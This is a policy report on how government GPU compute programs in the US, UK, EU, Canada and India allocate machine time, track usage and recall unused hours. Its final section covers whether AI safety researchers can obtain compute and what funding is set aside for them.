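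The average request was about 335,000 GPU-hours, or 38 GPUs for a year. That is worth $670,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Founders can get this time free, so they have little reason to ask for less. Successful startups can receive up to 1 million hours each, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The government responded to the demand by doubling the startups' computing time, but it didn't announce how many hours that was. Until the expansion of the AI Research Resource adds enough new machines, every extra hour for startups takes an hour from academics on Isambard-AI. EuroHPC deals with the same conflict by capping industrial AI projects at 30% of its share of machine time, according to EuroHPC JU (2025).

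The US Department of Energy's program for very large projects also has more applicants than it can serve. For 2026 it received 143 proposals for more than 141 million node-hours on three machines, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Reviewers took four months and selected 75 projects, just over half of those that applied. Many of the rejected teams had presumably done a lot of preparation, since applicants have to show that their software can run on a machine of that size.

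### What NAIRR has achieved

The NAIRR pilot has supported more than 800 research projects since January 2024, according to NSF. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, puts the number at about 900 for the first two and a half years, but this includes educators as well as research teams. Either way, the pilot has added around 30 projects a month. NSF also counts 6,000 students, and says the projects and students come from all 50 states.

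These totals don't show how hard it is to get in. NSF reports how many projects it supported but not how many proposals it received, refused or cut, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate from its announcements. Reviewers choose among proposals, and the matching committee can reduce the winners' requests. ACCESS publishes its approval rate, which is 91%. That is unusually high because most of its projects are small and reviewers mainly check that the request suits the machine.

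A count of projects also leaves out their size. A project with 500 GPU-hours counts the same as one with 500,000, so a program could double its count by halving the size of each award. NSF could fix both problems by publishing the same table as Canada, which shows the GPU time requested, available and awarded.

An American academic who wants a machine available through both programs can often apply through ACCESS and start work in nine days, while NAIRR takes six to eight weeks to decide and another one to three weeks to set up access. NAIRR's two-week route for start-up projects has reduced this difference. The longer process is worthwhile mainly for resources that ACCESS doesn't offer, such as donated cloud credits, unusual AI chips and access to commercial models. Researchers new to supercomputing may not know that they have a choice.

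In September 2026, NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run NAIRR's new operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The two will build a single national portal, coordinate the companies and agencies that provide computing, and train and support users. They also have to find out what keeps researchers from using the resource, and that work could produce the missing figures on refused applicants.

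The award took a year to arrange. NSF issued its call for bidders, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, in September 2025 and collected full proposals in February 2026, the month after the pilot was due to end. The pilot kept running in the meantime, so researchers didn't lose access.

The center's budget is about $7 million a year, for coordination, software and support. A better portal will probably help researchers get GPUs faster, but it won't add any. If the portal attracts more applicants and the supply stays the same, a larger share of them will get no GPU time.

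### A founder's complaint about paperwork

In October 2025, an AI founder tried to get a GPU from the EU's AI Factories and described the experience in a blog post, *EU AI factories require proposal calls and endless ethical questionnaires* (2025). The founder clicked a button marked "access now", expecting to pay a discounted price and log in to a GPU within minutes, as on a commercial cloud. Instead, the founder found a list of calls for proposals, followed by pages of questions about whether the project respected "human agency" and social and environmental well-being. The founder recommended subsidizing ordinary GPU rental from European cloud companies.

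This is the account of one founder, who had only just applied and didn't yet know the result. But other evidence supports part of it. EuroHPC has eight routes to its machines, and IT4Innovations offers to help applicants choose between them. A newcomer shouldn't have to understand the difference between "benchmark", "development" and "playground" access before asking for a few GPUs. A single form where applicants state how many hours they need, and for what, could direct each request to the right route.

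The ethics questions are also hard to justify for a small award. Every applicant will say they respect human agency, so officials learn almost nothing from the answers. If applicants were asked instead what data the project will use and what the model will do, staff could check the answers. For small awards, checking a sample of projects afterward would be enough.

The founder's comparison with a commercial cloud leaves out the fact that EuroHPC charges nothing. A cloud company can accept every customer because the price discourages people from using more than they need. A free machine needs some other way to limit demand, such as a queue, a lottery or a review. Even the EU's lightest application route is first come, first served, and EuroHPC JU warns scientific applicants that parts of some machines may be unavailable because of high demand.

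Review also catches requests for the wrong machine, such as one from a project whose software can't run on the chips it asked for. Staff can spot a team that needs help before it wastes its award. Some checks are legally required. UK and EU law limits what governments can give to companies, so officials need to know what else a firm has received.

The founder prefers discounted rental, which is close to the system India chose. It is simpler for a startup with money, and the price discourages frivolous requests. But it didn't fill India's GPUs, and it helps academics without a computing budget much less than free time does. The EU could reasonably offer subsidized rental to companies that need GPUs for customers and free machine time for research.

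### Small quick awards or a few large ones

A program with a fixed number of GPU-hours can make many small awards or a few large ones. Isambard-AI's 47.7 million hours a year would cover about 4,770 full Gateway awards, or 34 awards of the largest size in the 2026 open call.

Small awards let researchers find out what they need. The Alliance advises researchers to start using GPUs before applying for a large amount, because that is the best way to estimate their needs. Small awards also spread the risk, since some projects will fail and nobody can reliably predict which. Elaborate review is hard to justify for small awards, because reviewing a proposal costs about the same whatever its size.

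The Canadian figures show how large the cost of applying can be relative to a small award. The Alliance puts the full cost of a reference GPU unit at C$1,167 a year, so the smallest request it accepts, 25 units, is worth about C$29,000. If the applicant, reviewers and staff together spend 60 hours on an application, at C$80 an hour, the process costs C$4,800, or 16% of a full award. If the Alliance grants only the average share, 31% of the request, the award is worth about C$9,000 and the process costs more than half that. If a request 20 times larger took the same 60 hours and were cut by the same proportion, the process would cost under 3% of the award.

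A2I2's *Suresh Neethirajan Awarded National High-Performance Computing Allocation through DRAC* (2026) reports that a Dalhousie University project on AI for livestock farming received 10 units of GPU time in the 2026 competition. That is less than one H100 for a year. The project also received ordinary computing time, which would have needed an application anyway, but a national peer review is a lot of work to allocate part of one GPU.

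The Alliance introduced its minimum partly to reduce the number of applications. When it raised the minimum in 2024, it received 37 fewer applications, but the number rose by 32 the next year. Groups below the minimum have no paperwork and compete for spare capacity. This arrangement takes little administrative work, but it serves those groups only while there is spare capacity.

Some research needs large awards. A team training a big model may need hundreds of GPUs at once, which ten small awards to different teams can't provide. Making fewer, larger awards also saves staff time. If each new project takes two days to set up, 34 projects need 68 days. Setting up 4,770 would take 9,540 days, a year's work for more than 40 full-time employees.

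Canada cuts most requests, on the principle that all applicants should share the shortage of computing time. This works for research that can be scaled down, for example by running fewer experiments. It can ruin a project that needs a certain minimum, because 31% of the hours needed to train a model produces only a partly trained model. A program could ask applicants for the smallest award that would still be useful, and reject requests for which it can't provide that much.

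The UK's Gateway route gives successful applicants a usable amount of compute and turns the others away. One member of the delivery team sorts each application into one of three tiers. Every two weeks, officials give the available hours first to the top tier, favoring people who have never used the machines, and then to the middle tier if any are left. When there are too many good applications, they choose partly at random. A draw is quicker than arguing over small differences between proposals and, as with the Dutch vouchers, makes later evaluation easier. But UKRI doesn't reconsider unlucky applicants in the next batch, so they have to apply again, even though keeping their applications for another two weeks would take almost no effort.

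Programs can also use small awards as a step toward large ones. ACCESS encourages new users to start with the smallest tier and move up. On the UK's "Innovator" route, for mid-sized projects, UKRI expects applicants to have used a small award already. If they haven't, it treats the first month as a trial and releases the full award only once the project has shown that it works, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours. The trial delays a good project very little, and it protects the program against teams that asked for far more than they could use, which reviewers often can't tell from a written proposal.

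A program can do this without giving up many large projects. If Isambard-AI's operators set aside a tenth of its hours, they could make 477 Gateway awards a year in place of three or four of the largest awards. Setting up that many small projects would take four or five employees, again assuming two days per project.

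## From awarded hours to used hours

Many projects that win time on a public machine are slow to start using it. NERSC is the US Department of Energy center that runs the Perlmutter supercomputer. Near the end of the first quarter of 2024, more than half of its projects had used less than 8% of their hours and over a fifth had used none, according to a notice it sent to project leaders (NERSC, 2024).

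### How much of their awards projects use

The Department of Energy's laboratories publish the clearest figures. INCITE, the competition for very large projects, gets 60% of the time on their largest machines. ALCC, run by the department's computing research office (ASCR), gets 30%, and the laboratories allocate the other 10% themselves, largely for trials and preparation. The 2024 figures below come from the *2024 Operational Assessment Report* of ALCF, the computing facility at Argonne, and from OLCF, the one at Oak Ridge.

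| Machine and program | Node-hours awarded | Node-hours used | Share used | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, INCITE | 38.8 million | 43.4 million | 112% | OLCF |
| Summit, one-year extension | 19.2 million | 21.4 million | 111% | OLCF |
| Polaris, INCITE | 3.4 million | 2.56 million | 75% | ALCF |
| Polaris, ALCC | 1.30 million | 0.60 million | 46% | ALCF |
| Polaris, laboratory's own awards | 2.86 million | 0.97 million | 34% | ALCF |

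The INCITE awards on Polaris include 0.9 million node-hours that Argonne added for some projects during the year. Use was 102% of the original 2.5 million target but varied widely by project. Six of the 17 projects used at least 85% of their hours, ten used between 32% and 73%, and one used 18%. Similar differences may not show in Oak Ridge's totals, because it also let projects run past their awards. The share of ALCC hours used is probably a little too low, since the reported awards still include hours that ALCC had started to take back.

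A machine can stay busy even when projects leave much of their awarded time unused. Argonne's Polaris supercomputer could have supplied at most 4.9 million node-hours in 2024. Argonne awarded about 7.6 million, and projects used 4.1 million of them, or 55%. Utilization was still almost 95%, because Argonne had awarded far more hours than Polaris could supply.

As of April 1, 2024, 34% of GPU projects at NERSC had used at least 90% of their award or were on pace to do so by the end of the year. By October 1 the share was 64%, according to NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*, so more than a third were still on course to use less than 90%.

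Neither EuroHPC nor the UK publishes the share of awarded hours that projects use. The UK probably has the data. By February 2026, the officials who award hours could track usage through its AI Research Resource portal, which had about 900 projects and 2,000 users (Alam, 2026, *AIRRPORT*).

### Why hours go unused

ALCF says ALCC awards saw low use because researchers turned to other machines, some projects weren't ready in time, and others changed their priorities. One project leader had received too few hours to be useful, and by the time ALCC added more, they had moved on. Another team received a very large award partway through the year and had time to use only 35% of it.

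Hiring is a common cause of late starts. Suppose a professor wins a one-year award that begins in April, but the researcher who will run the jobs arrives in September. The project has seven months to use twelve months of hours, so it needs 1.7 times as many GPUs at once as planned. Short awards leave even less room for delay, since a team that takes a month to prepare its data uses up a third of a three-month UK Gateway award.

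Getting code to run can also take longer than expected. Frontier uses AMD GPUs, while most AI software is written for Nvidia's. Isambard-AI pairs Nvidia GPUs with Arm-based CPUs, so researchers may have to rebuild software that ran on an Intel server.

Some projects are short of storage rather than GPUs. In February 2026, the US climate research center that runs the Derecho supercomputer was looking for projects to use its 328 GPUs, but warned that it would examine storage requests closely because one of its file systems was heavily used (CISL, *March 4th Deadline*, 2026).

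Finally, researchers save hours for the end of a project, when they know which experiments matter. This makes sense for each team but wastes capacity when many teams do it. BriCS, the Bristol center that runs Isambard-AI, asks projects to spread their use evenly because a late rush would overload the system. Suppose a machine's projects together hold one year of its capacity. If half of them save half their hours for the last month, and all other hours are used evenly, demand in that month is three and a half times what the machine can supply, and about a fifth of the year's capacity goes unused.

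### Why the queue is long while some chips are idle

Researchers on a shared machine usually submit each job to a scheduler, a program that decides what runs next. They state how many GPUs the job needs and the longest time it may take. Many schedulers apply a fair-share rule, which lowers users' priority as they use more of the machine. At the University of Malaya's computing center, using GPUs lowers a user's priority faster than using only CPUs, according to DICC (2026).

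Suppose a machine has 100 GPUs, 40 of them free, and the job at the front of the queue needs 64. Jobs on another 30 GPUs are due to finish in ten hours. If the scheduler gave the free GPUs to small jobs as they arrived, the large job might never start. It therefore reserves GPUs for the large job, and up to 400 GPU-hours can go unused while dozens of people wait.

Schedulers reduce this loss by backfilling, or letting a small job run early if it will finish before the large job is due to start. Backfilling depends on users' time estimates. A six-hour job would fit the ten-hour gap, but if its owner requested 24 hours to be safe, the scheduler leaves it in the queue.

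Users estimate their jobs' running times poorly. For *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), Sheinberg, Gupta and Li monitored 7,399 jobs on 319 GPUs in a university research cluster over ten days in fall 2024. Only about a fifth of the jobs had time requests within a factor of two of what they needed. About a third ran until they hit their time limit, although some of those were interactive sessions or programs that save their progress and continue later.

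In the same data, the median wait was nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several. Perhaps because of this, 95% of jobs were for a single GPU. Time limits add to the total wait for long training runs. On one 152-GPU section of Bristol's systems, a job can run for at most 24 hours, according to BriCS's *Job scheduling*. A ten-day run would need ten jobs there, and if each waited two days, the run would take a month.

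### Assigned chips and working chips

Utilization figures usually count a GPU as used while a job holds it, and centers such as IT4I in the Czech Republic charge for it on the same basis.

Measuring how hard a chip is working is more difficult. The most common measure is the share of time in which any program was running on the GPU. Nvidia's A100 has 108 processing units, and a program that uses only one of them can register as 100%. A stricter measure is the average share of units that are active.

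| Machine | Sample | Assigned to jobs | Working | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | All of 2024 | 94.7% | About three-quarters of jobs used their GPUs for half the time or less | Argonne National Laboratory; Cornelius and colleagues |
| Perlmutter | Assigned: January–May 2026. Working: 75,703 jobs in March 2025 | 82.7% or 89.0% | Median job: 38% on up to four GPUs, 45% on five to eight, about 20% on more than 512 | NERSC; Cankur and colleagues |
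| Frontier | All of 2024 | 86.7% | n/a | OLCF |
| University cluster | 319 GPUs for ten days in fall 2024 | n/a | 29% of processing units | Sheinberg and colleagues |
| Academic AI cluster | 756 GPUs for 31 days in early 2026; jobs of at least two hours | n/a | 61% of assigned time | Lei and colleagues |

The two Perlmutter figures for assigned time come from NERSC's *Perlmutter Utilization* (2026). The lower one is a share of all 1,792 GPU nodes, and the higher one is a share of the roughly 1,660 in service on a typical day.

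The last column mixes several definitions of work, some of them generous. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni et al., 2025) leaves out jobs that used their GPUs less than 1% of the time, so the true figures for Perlmutter are somewhat lower. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez et al., 2026) counts a chip as active if any one of its compute or memory readings reached 5%.

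Power draw is a useful check because it doesn't depend on how anyone defines work. The four GPUs in a Polaris node can draw up to 1,600 watts. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (Cornelius, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that they typically drew about 400 watts, half of which is what they draw when idle.

Some of the idle time comes from how researchers write their programs. Lei and colleagues found that no program was loaded on the GPU for 24% of assigned time, for example because the job was still downloading a large model. For another 15%, a program was loaded but barely active, often just after moving data on or off the chip. On Perlmutter, the scheduler causes part of the loss by assigning GPUs in groups of four, even to a user who asks for one.

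An operator could recover some of this by running several jobs on one GPU, as Sheinberg and colleagues recommend. Three-quarters of the single-GPU jobs in their sample used less than a fifth of the GPU's memory and processing units. But jobs that share a GPU can slow each other down or run out of memory. The University of Malaya has a simpler rule, under which staff may cancel a job that has used less than 10% of its resources for a third of its requested time.

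Giving each researcher a machine would probably waste more capacity. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) estimates that individually assigned academic machines would have utilization below 30%, though this figure was not measured.

### Taking unused hours back

Several operators recall hours from slow projects and give them to others.

| Operator or program | When it checks | Which projects lose hours | How much they lose |
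|---|---|---|---|
| NERSC (2024 rule) | April, July and October | Those that have used less than they planned | Half the difference |
| ALCC (from 2026) | November 1, four months in | Those that have used under 10%, or 10–25% | 25%, or 15%, of unused hours |
| ALCC (from 2026) | March 1, eight months in | Those that have used under 25%, or 25–50% | 50%, or 25%, of unused hours |
| LUMI (EuroHPC, Finland) | After six months | Those that have used 40% or less | 40% of the original award |
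| INCITE projects at Argonne | Start of the fifth and ninth months | Those that staff judge to be far behind | Varies |

The ALCC rules come from ASCR's *Allocation Reduction Information*. LUMI's rule, which follows a EuroHPC decision, applies only to non-industrial projects in the two largest categories, according to LUMI (2026).

The LUMI rule treats projects with similar usage very differently. If two projects each have 100,000 hours, one that has used 39,000 after six months has 21,000 left after the cut, while one that has used 41,000 still has 59,000. A project leader just below the threshold therefore has a strong reason to run jobs that aren't worth running. Under the NERSC rule, a project with a small shortfall loses only a few hours. A project that planned to use 2,500 of its 10,000 node-hours by April but used 1,000 loses 750.

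There is little evidence on how well recall works, and no operator has published a comparison with and without it. NERSC says recall keeps Perlmutter busy and shortens queues late in the year. The share of projects on course to use their awards rose between April and October 2024, but much of that would probably have happened anyway as teams hired people and fixed their code.

ALCC's experience on Polaris suggests that recalling hours does little good if they reach other projects too late. In 2023–24, the program took time back from some of its larger projects and made new awards during the year, but use stayed low. Under its new schedule, the first cut comes after four months instead of seven. ASCR scheduled that cut for November 1, 2026, so it is too early to know the effect.

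### Does recall punish irregular research?

Research often proceeds unevenly. A team may spend six months collecting data and then need most of its hours in the following three. Recalling unused hours can penalize that team for working in a sensible order, while it rewards groups that always have another simulation to run.

NERSC asks applicants how much they will use in each quarter and compares their actual use with that plan. Suppose a project plans to use 10,000 of its 100,000 hours in the first half of the year and 90,000 in the second. If it follows that plan, it loses nothing at NERSC, but on LUMI it would lose 40,000 hours and have 50,000 left for 90,000 hours of work. NLR, a US energy laboratory, also compares use with each project's plan, partly because more and more of its users wanted different amounts in different quarters, according to its *Resource Allocation Reductions*.

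Applicants could get around this by planning to use nearly everything in the last quarter. NERSC looks at the total for each quarter and contacts users if too many of them choose the same one. Applicants also can't plan for a researcher who quits or a dataset that arrives late. For such cases, ALCC warns project leaders two weeks before a cut and considers written requests for exemption. NERSC lets projects ask for hours back, doesn't cut new projects' hours in their first 60 days, and exempts exploratory and educational awards.

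These safeguards answer most of the objection, though they depend on the researcher noticing the warning and writing in time. Losing hours it would never have used does not harm a project, and another project can still use an extra 20,000 hours if it gets them in April.

### Letting other jobs fill the gaps

An operator can also fill idle time with other work without taking hours away from projects. On Argonne's smaller clusters, a project that has used up its award can keep running jobs of up to 12 hours in a low-priority queue (LCRC, *Fiscal Year 2026 Q2 Allocations*, 2026). People who missed the application deadline could use the same queue for the first quarter (LCRC, *Fiscal Year 2026 Allocations & Renewals*). In France, projects that are ahead of their expected use can run "bonus jobs" automatically, and the national center closes a project once it reaches 125% of its award (CEA, *Project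 accounting*).

Oak Ridge's 2024 results are the best evidence that such rules affect how many awarded hours projects use. INCITE projects were slightly behind schedule on Frontier for much of the year. In October, OLCF stopped penalizing projects that had exceeded their award, as long as they stayed below 125% of it. It also gave projects that weren't continuing into 2025 an extra month. INCITE ended up using 112% of its awarded hours. Projects tend to speed up toward a deadline, so the rule change doesn't explain the whole increase.

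The UK rewards projects on one of its AI Research Resource routes for using their hours. A project that has used over 90% of its hours can request a single top-up of 50%, according to UKRI, if it has enough time left to use the extra hours.

Operators also award more hours than they expect to have. In 2024, OLCF received 169 proposals for Summit's final year, accepted 108 and described the total as an over-allocation of about 150%. Projects used more hours than they had received, but Summit's utilization was only 73%. The awards equaled 59% of the 32.4 million node-hours available that year, so OLCF had evidently planned for a much smaller supply. Over-awarding fills a machine only if the operator estimates both supply and use well.

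Filling gaps in the schedule keeps chips busy, but experienced groups gain most, because a team can use spare time at short notice only if its code already works and it has more experiments waiting. An auditor should check whether a machine's high utilization comes from the projects that the program chose or from a few large users using more hours than they were awarded.

### Getting slow projects started

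Before ALCF takes hours back, its staff contact the slow project and help with whatever is holding it up, such as moving data or adapting code. ALCF says this works most of the time but gives no figures. OLCF assigns liaisons who help users move their code to its machines and make it run well on thousands of GPUs. OLCF credits these liaisons for much of the large-scale work on Frontier.

Many of these helpers are research software engineers, programmers who specialize in scientific code. Centers differ in how much help they provide. NERSC says its 2026 call for AI projects offers advice on running jobs but generally not on developing models. In Bristol, project leaders can add engineers from their own university, if it employs any. BriCS says it can't extend a project or add hours itself, so a team that loses a month to a software fault has to ask the body that made the award.

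Argonne has begun training university support staff. Its Lighthouse program gives university computing centers access to its machines, training and a contact at the laboratory, so that they can prepare local researchers. The program had three partners in 2024, and two of them had introduced researchers to Argonne's systems.

Checking whether a project is ready costs less before the award than after it. NERSC's *ERCAP 2026 Guidance* requires applicants for GPU time on Perlmutter to show that their code is ready for GPUs. New AI projects there start with up to 10,000 node-hours, or 40,000 GPU-hours, and can get more by showing they can use it. Strict checks may exclude the newcomers who most need help unless a program also offers small trial awards.

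A rough calculation suggests that engineers can pay for themselves. An engineer who costs $150,000 a year might support ten projects with 100,000 GPU-hours each. At $2 an hour, those awards are worth $2 million, so the engineer would cover the cost by raising the share of hours used by 7.5 percentage points. The engineer saves fewer idle hours on a crowded machine, where other jobs would have filled the gaps, so the benefit there comes mainly from code that does more work in each hour.

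## Whether AI safety researchers can get the compute

AI safety researchers can get some compute from most public programs, but governments tend to reserve their largest awards for other subjects or for firms with a product to sell. Many safety projects are also too small for those awards, so they depend on smaller ones that are quicker to get.

### What safety projects need

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* defines AI safety research narrowly. The institute, a UK government body that studies risks from advanced AI, funds work on how to stop AI systems from endangering collective security even if they try to, and on how to design systems that don't try. Broader definitions add interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), robustness (whether a model holds up against attacks and unusual inputs) and evaluation (measuring what a model can and will do).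 The broader definition is more useful for judging compute programs because these three kinds of work nearly always need GPUs, while much alignment theory needs none.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further on new data, is among the least compute-intensive kinds of experiment. Safety researchers use it to find out, for instance, how easily someone could undo a model's safety training. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024), a report for a Spanish-speaking think tank on global risks, gives the Alpaca model as an example of a small job, which took three hours on eight A100s, or 24 GPU-hours. A full study needs many such runs. Testing five models on eight sets of training data, with five repeats of each combination, would take 200 runs, or 4,800 GPU-hours.

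Studying a model's internals takes more compute because the researcher has to keep the whole model in memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs 13 of them, or 16 in practice because servers usually hold eight. A researcher who has those 16 GPUs for 40 hours a week over half a year uses 16,640 GPU-hours. The GPUs sit idle for many of those hours while the researcher thinks about the last result.

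The compute an evaluation needs depends mainly on how much text the models write. Suppose a team runs ten models 50 times on each of 1,000 tasks, and each attempt takes 20,000 tokens (word fragments). The models write 10 billion tokens in total. If an eight-GPU server produces 2,000 tokens a second, the job takes about 1,400 hours, or 11,000 GPU-hours.

| Project | Assumptions | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
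|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning experiments | 200 runs of 24 GPU-hours | 4,800 | $9,600 |
| Large evaluation | 10 billion tokens, 2,000 a second on eight GPUs | 11,000 | $22,000 |
| Internals of a trillion-parameter model | 16 GPUs, 40 hours a week for 26 weeks | 16,640 | $33,000 |

One award suggests these estimates are about right. NAIRR gave a computer scientist in Utah 20,000 hours on Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois, to test methods of shrinking language models, according to the University of Utah. The project examines whether shrinking the models makes them less accurate, less robust or more biased. A NAIRR project on AI vision models, unrelated to safety, got 50,000 GPU-hours on the same machine, according to NYU Tandon.

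Some safety research needs much more compute. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, is building a system meant to be safe by design. Training even a mid-sized model could take hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, and most academic teams don't work at that scale.

### Which programs are open to them

NAIRR is the easiest program for a safety researcher to enter. Its first call, in 2024, was for projects on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", according to MeriTalk's *NSF, DoE Award 35 Projects First-Round Access to NAIRR Pilot*. The topic is no longer central, and by June 2026 interpretability, security and trust shared one of six research priorities with AI methods for scientific discovery, according to Atkins and colleagues. But safety projects still qualify, and so do nonprofits.

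The UK has moved further away from safety in its calls for large projects. In June 2025 it invited proposals to use Isambard-AI for fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defense and national security, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). A safety project could have fitted under fundamental AI research or defense and national security, but only universities and public research bodies could apply, and they had one week to do so.

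The next call, in November, let charities and businesses apply but narrowed the eligible subjects. The UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) lists materials, nuclear fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technologies and AI-driven scientific discovery. The 2026 call kept the same list and offered no money for staff, according to ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research*. A team studying whether automated laboratory systems mislead their users might qualify under scientific discovery, but one studying how chatbots deceive people probably wouldn't. Each of the three projects above would also need less than the call's minimum of 50,000 GPU-hours.

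The UK's small Gateway awards are a better prospect. They give up to 10,000 GPU-hours, which would cover the fine-tuning study and most of the evaluation. The rapid route for small and medium-sized organizations gives up to 20,000, which would cover any of the three.

In the EU, access depends on the type of organization applying. The Fast Lane route would cover any of the three projects, but only for a startup or small firm. A university team has to use the AI-for-science route, which is open to all scientific users, with or without a public grant. EuroHPC JU intends that route for research that uses AI models as part of its workflow. This description doesn't exclude teams that study the models themselves, although reviewers may be more used to projects that apply AI to biology or physics.

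EuroHPC's rules used to be a poor fit for safety research. In 2024, the smallest request it accepted on its route for AI projects was 7,000 node-hours on a machine with four A100s per node, or 28,000 GPU-hours. Bas and Acelas pointed out that this was about a thousand times what the Alpaca fine-tuning took. Projects could also use only 10% of their hours to run finished models, which is most of what evaluation and interpretability teams do. Newer routes let startups and beginners request much less.

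Canada's AI Compute Access Fund could help an established safety company but not a university or nonprofit. The smallest project it supports costs C$100,000, enough for roughly 36,000 GPU-hours at $2 an hour, which is more than any of the three projects needs. Canada's academic compute competition is fairer to safety research because reviewers judge the methods and not the importance of the subject. But the smallest request it accepts is about two H100s for a year, or 18,000 GPU-hours, so a professor would have to combine several projects in one application or rely on spare capacity.

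India's mission budgets about ₹20 crore, or 0.2% of its total, for Safe and Trusted AI. That share understates the compute available to safety researchers, who can apply like anyone else for subsidized GPUs funded from a separate and much larger part of the budget. Their problem is the price, because at ₹92 an hour, the 16,640 GPU-hours for studying a large model's internals would cost about $17,000, which a university laboratory would have to find elsewhere.

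| Program | Can safety researchers apply? | Do the award sizes fit? |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | Yes, including nonprofits | Yes |
| UK open call, 2026 | Only if the project fits another subject | No, the minimum is 50,000 GPU-hours |
| UK Gateway | Probably | For smaller projects |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | Startups and small firms only | Yes |
| EuroHPC AI for science | Yes, though it mainly supports applied AI | Probably |
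| Canada's fund | Only established small firms | No, the minimum is about 36,000 GPU-hours |
| Canada's academic competition | Yes, if a professor leads | Only for combined projects |
| IndiaAI Mission | Yes, if they can pay their share | Yes |

### How many safety projects win awards

No program publishes a count of its safety projects, but a few short lists of awards allow a rough count. IBM and the AI Alliance's *NAIRR Deep Partnership Program*, which gives academics access to the companies' tools and staff, selected eight projects. One, on interpreting models that handle both text and images, is clearly safety research, and another, on making AI agents more reliable, arguably is. The University of Utah also lists eight NAIRR awards. One, on detecting misalignment in language models, is clearly safety research, and another, on compressed models, arguably is.

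Two of the 16 are clear cases of AI safety research, or four counting the arguable ones. Even if these were a random sample of NAIRR's awards, the true share of clear cases could be anywhere from about 2% to 38%. The sample isn't random, because the partnership list favors work on IBM's software. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* highlights five projects, of which one is about models' internal workings and one is about the security of AI coding assistants, but NSF chose them for publicity.

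In Europe, four startups won a competition for large AI models and shared 8 million GPU-hours, according to LUMI. All four work on language technology. One analyzes hate speech, but that work addresses safety on social media, not the safety of AI. The 8 million GPU-hours would have covered 400 projects the size of the one in Utah.

A count for EuroHPC as a whole would be harder because EuroHPC JU's published project list had 475 entries, about a fifth of the projects the JU had supported by January 2026.

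NAIRR publishes its past awards, so an auditor could estimate the share that goes to safety research by classifying a random sample. The Federation of American Scientists used this method on NSF computing grants for *Trust Issues*. It drew 100 abstracts at random from each year's roughly 1,000 grants and sorted the relevant ones into interpretability, robustness and safety, fairness, and privacy. If 12% of a random sample of 100 NAIRR awards were safety projects, the true share would probably lie between 6% and 18%, which is precise enough to show whether safety gets a tenth of the awards or a third. The auditor would still need to know how many compute hours each project received, because a program could support many safety projects and give each of them very little.

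### Funds set aside for safety

The UK's Alignment Project is the largest public scheme for alignment research that includes computing. It launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. Researchers could get grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. At an assumed £3 per GPU-hour, the full £5 million would buy about 1.7 million hours.

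More than 800 teams applied to the fund. The AI Security Institute invited 101 to submit full proposals and funded 60 in February 2026, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. Divided evenly, the Amazon credits would give each project about 28,000 GPU-hours, enough for any of the three projects above. Some of the winners are economists and mathematicians who need little computing, so the other projects could get more.

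The AI Security Institute said in February that a second round would open in the summer, but it didn't. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. About 740 teams had been turned down in the first round, and any that spent the spring improving their proposals had no second round to submit them to.

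A smaller scheme, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, computing is available only case by case. The institute pays grants monthly in arrears, with exceptions for groups that need money in advance. Applicants must also propose research that wouldn't happen without the grant. Few of the general compute programs test for this so directly.

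The Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research help fund the UK's Alignment Project. The closest EU equivalent is research grants. HaDEA (2026), the agency that manages many of the EU's digital grants, lists projects on trustworthy AI, including one on safe collaboration between people and machines, but these grants don't include supercomputer time. Bas and Acelas proposed giving the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on advanced models, its own pool of computing to share with academics and independent evaluators. They also wanted it to hand out API credits, which pay for using a company's model over the internet.

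Outside government, the best-known source of compute is a cluster of 256 A100s run by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Running nonstop, it could supply 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, enough for about 110 projects of 20,000 hours. By September 2024 it had supported more than a hundred papers, but demand outgrew it. At one point the center turned away all applicants, explaining on its application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, that limited capacity had led it to favor professors. Later it accepted new outside users only if they already had a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, according to its *Compute Cluster* page.

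OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered outside researchers free credits for their models, directly and through NAIRR. These credits are often the only way to test a closed model at scale. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the 10-billion-token evaluation above would cost $100,000 on a commercial model. That is several times the cost of running it with an open model on rented GPUs, and free supercomputer time can't be used to pay for it.

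### The case for subsidizing safety compute

A company that discovers how to stop models from deceiving people can use the result in its own products, but most of the benefit goes to its rivals' customers and to the public. It therefore has less reason to pay for the research than society does. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* estimates that the AI industry spends about 2% of its research budget on safety, against 50–90% in some other industries. The comparison is rough, because much of what a drug company spends goes on legally required trials, and AI companies do some safety work as part of ordinary product development. But the gap would be large even if the true share for AI were ten times higher.

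The Brussels think tank cites a survey in which few leading companies were working on whether AI systems report their own beliefs and reasoning accurately, or on the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. Outside researchers are the obvious people to study these subjects.

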